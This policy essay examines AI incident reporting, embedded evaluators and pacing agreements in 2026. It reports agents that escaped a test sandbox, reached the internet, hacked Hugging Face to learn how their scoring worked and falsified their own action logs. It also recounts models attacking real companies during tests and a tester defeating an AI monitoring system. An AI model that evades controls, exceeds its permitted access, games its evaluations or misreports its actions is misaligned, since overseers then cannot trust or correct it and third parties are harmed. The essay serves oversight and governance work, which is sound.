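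Agents that were stuck began leaving messages for other agents on an internal server that supplied them with software. They then used an unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part.

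Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but did not know which model they used (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials while responding to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face of the connection on 20 July and the public the next day.

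This was quick, but the first account was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention that staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Some of that history came out at a security conference on 5 August, where executives described how the agents had been passing notes before the attack, as Fortune (2026) reported. The rest came in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

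- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to the agents' activity. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software server. OpenAI removed the access it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the response did not grasp the importance of the message board.

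The August documents also gave other developers useful information. OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

On the same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first described them as looking for the test's solutions. The agents could already produce the right answers but wrongly believed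 that the scoring program would check how they got them.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. This is a problem for any reporting rule, because companies write their incident reports from those records.

METR's team did not examine the events of May or OpenAI's own response, because both were outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. It is fairly damaging to the company, which makes it more believable, but a regulator with investigative powers would not have had to rely on OpenAI's candour.

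### What a common rule would have required

California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. A deputy director of the state's emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had explained in July why this was likely, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a critical safety incident, and three of those categories require actual harm such as injury or death. The remaining category applies only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

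Arnold and Llerena object that a company often cannot know whether an incident meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and that reporting is supposed to produce that information. The timing here supports them, since the strongest public evidence of deception, the falsified records, appeared 16 days after the hearing. Even that evidence might not have been enough to show that the incident met the conditions, because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program and the link to a catastrophe would still be arguable.

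The European rule is broader, but the AI Act covers models on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether it applies to a research model that never leaves the company. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack is a stronger basis for arguing that OpenAI had to file a report with the AI Office.

If a common protocol had covered any case in which an AI agent gets internet access or administrator rights that its developer has forbidden, the reporting deadlines would have depended on which discovery they were counted from.

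| What OpenAI's staff discovered | Date | Report due under a 5-day rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Administrator-level control of the software server | 5 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| Link to the Hugging Face attack | 20 July | 25 July | 4 August |

OpenAI beat both deadlines in the last row by publishing after one day. A common rule would have made more difference after the first discovery. Even with a 15-day deadline, a report would have been due a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The report might not have prevented the attack, since officials might never have read a short note about agents leaving one another messages. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write it and get it approved, which would have made the leaders who handled the July response more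 likely to know about the message board.

Such a rule needs to define discovery carefully. If the reporting period starts only when senior managers understand an incident, a company that passes warnings up slowly gets more time to report. Starting it when any employee sees the forbidden behaviour would avoid this, but would also produce many trivial reports.

### How Anthropic, Meta and Google followed

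OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and found three incidents the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), so without the search they might never have found out.

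Anthropic's post is detailed and often unflattering. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and continued its attack after recognising that the company was real. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

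Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the test setup was faulty. It also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. The distinction is fair for much of what happened, but less convincing for Opus 4.7. A company that writes its own incident report chooses how to classify the incident, and it obviously prefers the less damaging classification. The search also missed a fourth incident, so a reporting rule should require corrections as well as first reports.

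Meta published much less. On 5 August, after The Information had reported the story from unnamed sources, Meta confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in another company's service during testing. In the statement carried by Shepparton News, it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the outside firm running the test, and described the event as "similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed the victim's internal systems, a detail missing from Meta's statement. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) then wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about how Meta contained its models and who had authorised weaker safeguards.

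Google took the longest to disclose its incidents. In May, during a test by Irregular, its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials from a public repository. Irregular says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal found out about them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*; Willison, 2026).

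| Company | When the intrusions happened | When the company knew | When the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI's own post, after the victim's |
| Anthropic | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic's own search and post |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August | Short statement after a press report |
| Google | May | Late July | 18 September | Short statement after a newspaper's questions |

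Google's reason for not disclosing the incident publicly was that Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Google also did not consider the behaviour misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It had told the victims, which is the most urgent duty after a break-in. But disclosure was voluntary, and Anthropic chose to publish a similar accident involving the same testing firm, even though its model had also stopped by itself. Reports of incidents that end well are useful to outsiders too, because they help show which models stop and which continue.

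Faster sharing between the companies would not have prevented most of these accidents, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the faulty setup until late July. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April and Google's from May.

### Why companies hold back

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, since an incident report may reveal how a company trains its models or what an unreleased one can do. The usual remedy is confidential filing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. But confidentiality prevents the public from checking the regulator's work. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use inside a state agency with limited authority to act on it. They want states to share reports with federal agencies and close allies, which would make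 the reports more useful but also increase the number of people who could leak them.

Details that help defenders can also help attackers. OpenAI told the maker of the software server about the flaws its agents had found so that the maker could fix them, and published the full technical account five weeks after its first post. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar approach to reporting, in which a company files a simple notice first and a fuller report once it has contained the problem. Companies might stretch the delay to avoid embarrassment, so a protocol should set an end date and let only the regulator extend it.

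Early publication also has benefits that are hard to predict. Hugging Face published its post before anyone knew the cause of the attack. It warned that commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack because their filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and it advised others to keep a capable open-weight model ready. Other companies could use that advice immediately.

Legal liability is probably a stronger deterrent. A frank report gives a victim's lawyers an account of what went wrong and who ignored the warnings. In a May 2026 brief on information sharing, the Frontier Model Forum asked for clearer legal protections (Frontier Model Forum (2026)). A safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they report, could be narrow or broad. The European Commission's is narrow and says only that reporting a serious incident is not an admission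 of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A broad one would bar lawsuits or fines over the incident itself. That would encourage more reports, but it would leave a victim such as Hugging Face to bear its own losses, and a careless company could escape punishment by reporting promptly. Protecting the report while still allowing lawsuits based on the underlying facts seems better.

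A company preparing to list its shares faces pressure both to disclose problems and to limit what it says publicly. In the United States, investors can sue over a misleading omission in the prospectus, so the company has to disclose serious problems. But its lawyers will also want to approve every public statement before the sale, because regulators restrict promotion during that period. A prospectus can still reveal safety information. In its amended prospectus of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models.

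Confidential filing is of limited help here, because a company cannot hide an important incident from people buying its shares. A protocol could instead let the company report to the regulator at once and then, after a short delay, to investors and the public together. During the delay, the regulator would hold information that could move the company's share price, so it would need strict rules against leaks and insider trading.

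### The cost of being the only one to admit a fault

A company that discloses an accident looks worse than a rival that had the same accident and kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. METR's investigators also worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this influenced their judgement on drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions.

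The order of events in 2026 fits this explanation. OpenAI had little choice about going first, because Hugging Face had already published and was investigating. Anthropic could then present its incidents as less serious than OpenAI's, and Meta could describe its own as similar to cases already known. Each admission made the next one less damaging, but not by enough to get everything disclosed, since Google still waited.

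The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. This makes commercial sense for a company that has already accepted the disadvantages of disclosure, because a stricter law would impose them on its rivals too. It is also one of the better arguments for a mandatory rule, because a report no longer singles a company out when every company has to report.

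Anonymised pooling is a milder remedy, in which a trusted body collects reports, removes the names and publishes the lessons. American aviation has done this since 1976 through a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty, although accidents and crimes do not qualify. California's emergency office must do something similar from 2027, publishing an annual summary of incidents without the companies' names.

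The method suits aviation because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only about half a dozen leading American developers, so readers could often guess which company a report described, and a case as unusual as the Hugging Face attack would be impossible to disguise. Anonymity also prevents customers from avoiding a company with a bad record. Pooling is therefore most useful for near misses, such as the message board in May, which companies would otherwise have little reason to report. Any exchange between competitors must also comply with antitrust law.

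### When the public and rivals read the same figures

Some disclosures can't be aimed at one audience. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the measure uses the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages over all N tokens:

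loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of about 0.69. At 60%, the loss falls to about 0.51. Perplexity, the word in OpenAI's title, expresses the same result differently. It is e raised to the power of the loss, and in this example it falls from 2 to about 1.67.

The figures gave outsiders rare evidence of how fast a leading laboratory was progressing. METR used them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown. Such evidence would help a legislator decide whether a rule can wait two years.

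Rivals also learned from OpenAI's post that large improvements were still available, which OpenAI could show without publishing its methods. That knowledge alone can justify spending more to look for them. The post's suggestion that advances might come in an avalanche as soon as 2027 could also make competitors hurry. They could not tell exactly how they compared with OpenAI, because it had tested its models on its own private code.

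OpenAI could have given the figures to a regulator in confidence, but then METR could not have published its calculation. Publishing was probably the better choice, because rivals already track their own models' loss while the public had almost nothing comparable. A protocol could spread the commercial disadvantage by having every leading developer publish the same measure after the same delay. The developers would need a common sample of text that none of their models had trained on, and a body such as CAISI would have to keep that sample secret.

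## Letting outside evaluators into the companies

Even under a strict disclosure rule, each company writes the account of its own conduct, as OpenAI did with the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. A protocol can reduce reliance on these accounts by letting outside evaluators work inside the company and examine the evidence themselves.

### What a test of a finished model misses

Most outside testers reach a model through an API, the interface that software developers use to send requests and receive answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research organisation GovAI, argues that testers can learn little this way about risks that depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally. They can also learn little about whether a company is keeping its promises about training and the pace of development.

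If a company promises not to train its models to pass safety tests, the test results may not show whether it kept that promise, because a model that behaves well and one that has learned which answers pass may respond identically. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises this problem about the alignment scores companies already publish. To tell the two models apart, someone has to look at the training tasks, see how the company scored them, and test versions of the model saved during training.

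Internal use is even harder for outsiders to examine. A rule about testing before release would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Much of the danger also comes from the systems around a model. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a copy of the system for remote testers, but they would have had trouble confirming that it matched the constantly changing original.

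Release dates can mislead outsiders about a company's pace. If a company finishes a new model four months after its last release but holds it back for another eight, outsiders see a 12-month gap, and the company seems to be moving at a third of its real speed. An evaluator inside could compare the dates when the company finished each model and check how much computing power and staff time went into each.

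### The proposal of September 2026

The first step in Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing AI development is to embed evaluators in frontier companies. Each company would give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the training process and the finished models. It would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as Huamani and Chan describe. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of them.

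He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily presence, since someone who talks to staff every day hears about problems that no questionnaire would have covered. But bank examiners have more authority. Examiners of US national banks can by law look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot send them away, while an embedded evaluator has only the access that the company agrees to give. Even legal powers are not always enough. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that its supervisors had spotted weaknesses but had not got the bank to fix them quickly enough.

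### What the companies had done by December 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Anthropic made the first concrete arrangements. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and holding early talks with Hugging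 Face. METR sent six people, who can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR and Redwood Research carried out two short assessments at OpenAI. METR published the second, a test of OpenAI's monitoring, on 22 October. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its live system, but METR had not verified this.

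| Company | Evaluators | Time inside | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One from METR | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| OpenAI, July–August | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six days | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI, published in October | One from METR, one from Redwood | Three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| Anthropic, August–October | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Eleven weeks | Whether AI was speeding up research |

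The investigators had only six days to examine the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The outside auditors promised in the White House Accord need not have access of this kind.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before METR staff moved into the company. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model.

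METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, followed a similar pattern. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. METR gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

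Access particularly affected METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is also the kind of reassurance that expires. METR's next assessment examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

METR began work on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 12 August, about a month before Amodei's essay. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or the internal systems,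 as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

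When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The doubling is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could be much higher or lower, and the estimate may not apply to messier real-world work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On that estimate, if the overall rate had doubled, Anthropic would have moved at roughly 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

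The access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

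METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the assessment. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic published its prospectus, which included its own disclosure about AI-accelerated research.

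### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, the company said it wanted to avoid speeding up its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

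Anthropic gave a serious reason for secrecy. An assessment of how AI speeds up research could easily become a guide to doing it, which would defeat the purpose of slowing down. But Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decided how much was necessary. OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss 17 days later, so at least some internal measures of progress can be made public.

Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. But that report was about misalignment, whereas the November assessment covered how a company improves its models, which is probably its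 most valuable secret. An agreement on pace would need the same evidence as the November assessment.

Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company's promise to spend more on safety is the sort of claim that an embedded evaluator is supposed to verify.

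### The terms of access

A company has a good argument for choosing its own evaluator, because it must trust the evaluator with its secrets. But an evaluator who depends on the company for income has a reason to judge it leniently. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free access to its models, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Philanthropic funding might not cover a permanent team in every company.

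Accenture has the size that METR lacks, but much of its business is helping clients deploy AI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund them. Banking offers a better model, in which US national banks pay fees to their federal supervisor and the supervisor assigns the examiners. A protocol could require a similar levy from developers and let a public body choose the evaluators. A developer could still object to individual evaluators, as governments can with international nuclear inspectors.

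Charnock and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If an evaluator asks for more, they say, the company should provide it or explain why not. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of models throughout their life. Companies can reasonably prefer narrower access, since an evaluator checking the monitoring system does not need to know the next model's design. The duty to explain a refusal is valuable because the evaluator can publish that the company refused.

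Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right to redact and a statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions. METR was already allowed to make such a statement in November, and outsiders knew how much was missing only because it did. A protocol could go further by sending disputed redactions to a third person cleared to read the full text.

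A company needs to be able to shut out an evaluator who leaks, and it will want to do so within minutes. But if it can also end the contract whenever it likes, an evaluator who criticises it risks losing the chance to write another report. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but would also let it keep the worst results from being published. Financial auditing has a more useful rule. A listed American company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements. A protocol could copy this rule and also let evaluators publish whatever they had finished when the contract ended.

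**Whether a finding can delay a release.** Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that a company has taken enough time to make its models safe, which would mean little if the company could release a model without that confirmation. But a small private organisation that blocked a product worth billions for a bad reason would answer to nobody, and METR itself doubts that its methods would catch every danger. Charnock and colleagues instead propose that serious concerns go from a senior employee responsible for safety to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to a government agency if they remain unresolved. A workable compromise would be a short automatic hold after a serious finding, during which the board had to publish its answer and which only a regulator could extend.

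### Access on the company's terms

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution objects that independent auditing will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish the measures they commit to. The November assessment largely supports this, since Anthropic decided what to redact and dropped a check that METR had planned.

Supporters can reply that METR published conclusions awkward for Anthropic, including that the company's evidence was inadequate and that it had plausibly crossed a threshold. Anthropic also says it wants to move beyond voluntary access. In November, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, and the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support their funding, access and independence. Both replies have some merit, but they mostly support Tabassi's view that the rules need to come from outside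 the companies. Anthropic has been fairly open so far, but a voluntary scheme doesn't oblige it to remain so, or oblige less willing companies to be open.

Companies that volunteer access also take on legal and reputational risks that companies refusing it avoid, as Charnock and colleagues concede. They cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An evaluator's notes could end up in court in the same way. A law requiring every leading developer to give access would remove the advantage of refusing.

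### Too few evaluators, and one evaluator for several rivals

Few organisations can do this work. Giving each of the six Accord companies a team as large as METR's at Anthropic would take 36 people with rare skills, and the same companies would like to hire many of them. One member of METR's November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to take staff away from research and pre-release testing. They also expect demand to make the profession grow over time, and they suggest standard contracts and shared methods to save effort.

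Evaluators also face a scientific problem that more money and staff will not solve. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra also thinks safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. For now, evaluators are better at finding specific faults, such as the mistake in Anthropic's monitoring, than at certifying that a company is safe.

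Leaks are the companies' main worry. Evaluators overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach problems, and METR has worked inside two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. METR is also a target for hackers. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

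Working on site reduces this risk, because the evaluator can use the company's computers and leave the files there. Companies can also vet evaluators, log what they open, check their notes when they leave, and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. Senior US bank examiners face a one-year ban on working for certain banks they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival.

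A ban on changing jobs does not help when one organisation works for two rivals at once. METR could assign separate teams that do not discuss their clients, as law firms do, though this is hard for a small organisation with few specialists. It would also lose some of the benefit of a shared evaluator, who may notice that two companies have made the same mistake. Charnock and colleagues note, for example, that faulty test setups let models from both Anthropic and Meta break into outside systems.

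## Agreeing to slow down, and why no developer wants to do it alone

Evaluators inside a company can check whether it keeps to an agreed pace, but the companies must first agree on one. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while a pause stops that growth for a time. In a mid-2026 report quoted by the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The main proposals differ widely on all three points.

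### From a failed test to a full pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) makes the mildest proposal, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities and slow down only if a model fails. The developer of that model stops some of its work, such as training or releasing the model, and tells the other developers, who stop related work too. They study the ability, add safeguards, and resume only when their models meet agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, which differ in who makes the decision to pause. Developers could act voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, hire the same auditor, or obey a law.

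With a shared trigger, a false alarm at one developer would stop all of them. If six developers each run one test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%.

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's rivals had no obligation to stop as well.

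A limit on recursive self-improvement is stricter, because it applies even when every test goes well. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The wait is easy to measure, but it's harder to decide which models are significantly more capable, and which research counts as improving the next model rather than making it safe. Anthropic makes both decisions in its own trial of the idea, but a law would have to give them to a regulator.

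The waiting period matters more as research speeds up. If a new generation of models takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds only about 8%. If AI cuts that to one month, the same wait adds nearly 50%. If developers need each generation's help to start building the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast research became, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six. But a waiting period doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last.

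General pacing limits AI capability itself, whether people or AI systems produce it. Amodei would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that reach them without matching improvements in safety and security. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

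They suggest measuring models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they do not say where that limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure for this purpose because it mostly captures what a model learns in the first stage of training. A developer could keep its score within the limit while making the model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

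The best-known proposal for a full pause is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter included no test for whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI that same month, but no leading developer paused.

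A newer proposal is easier to check. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government start with a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models rather than training new ones. An inspector would then only need to know what the chips were doing, not how capable a model was.

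### The calls to slow down in 2026

According to Anthropic's mid-2026 report on recursive self-improvement, a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the passage in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a pause "literally impossible". He thought China was not even the main reason, since "Elon Musk would never slow down".

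In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools for a slowdown before the government got involved.

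Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. In 2023, he had thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, he wrote, models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so researchers could make good use of extra time. He was also more worried, and thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

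His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. The first is for companies to let in embedded evaluators. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third is for democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

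Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, agreed with the essay within hours, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). So did Altman, who wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" and that slowing down would be well worth it. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, as Huamani and Chan report. President Trump pushed back, and so did Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips would be in less demand during a slowdown.

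On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. **Testing and auditing.** The government or licensed third parties test models and can block both releases and internal training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies must admit them, as Anthropic already does.
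4. **A speed limit.** A company waits before using a much better model to build its successor.
5. **Pacing.** A company can't train or deploy a model past a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

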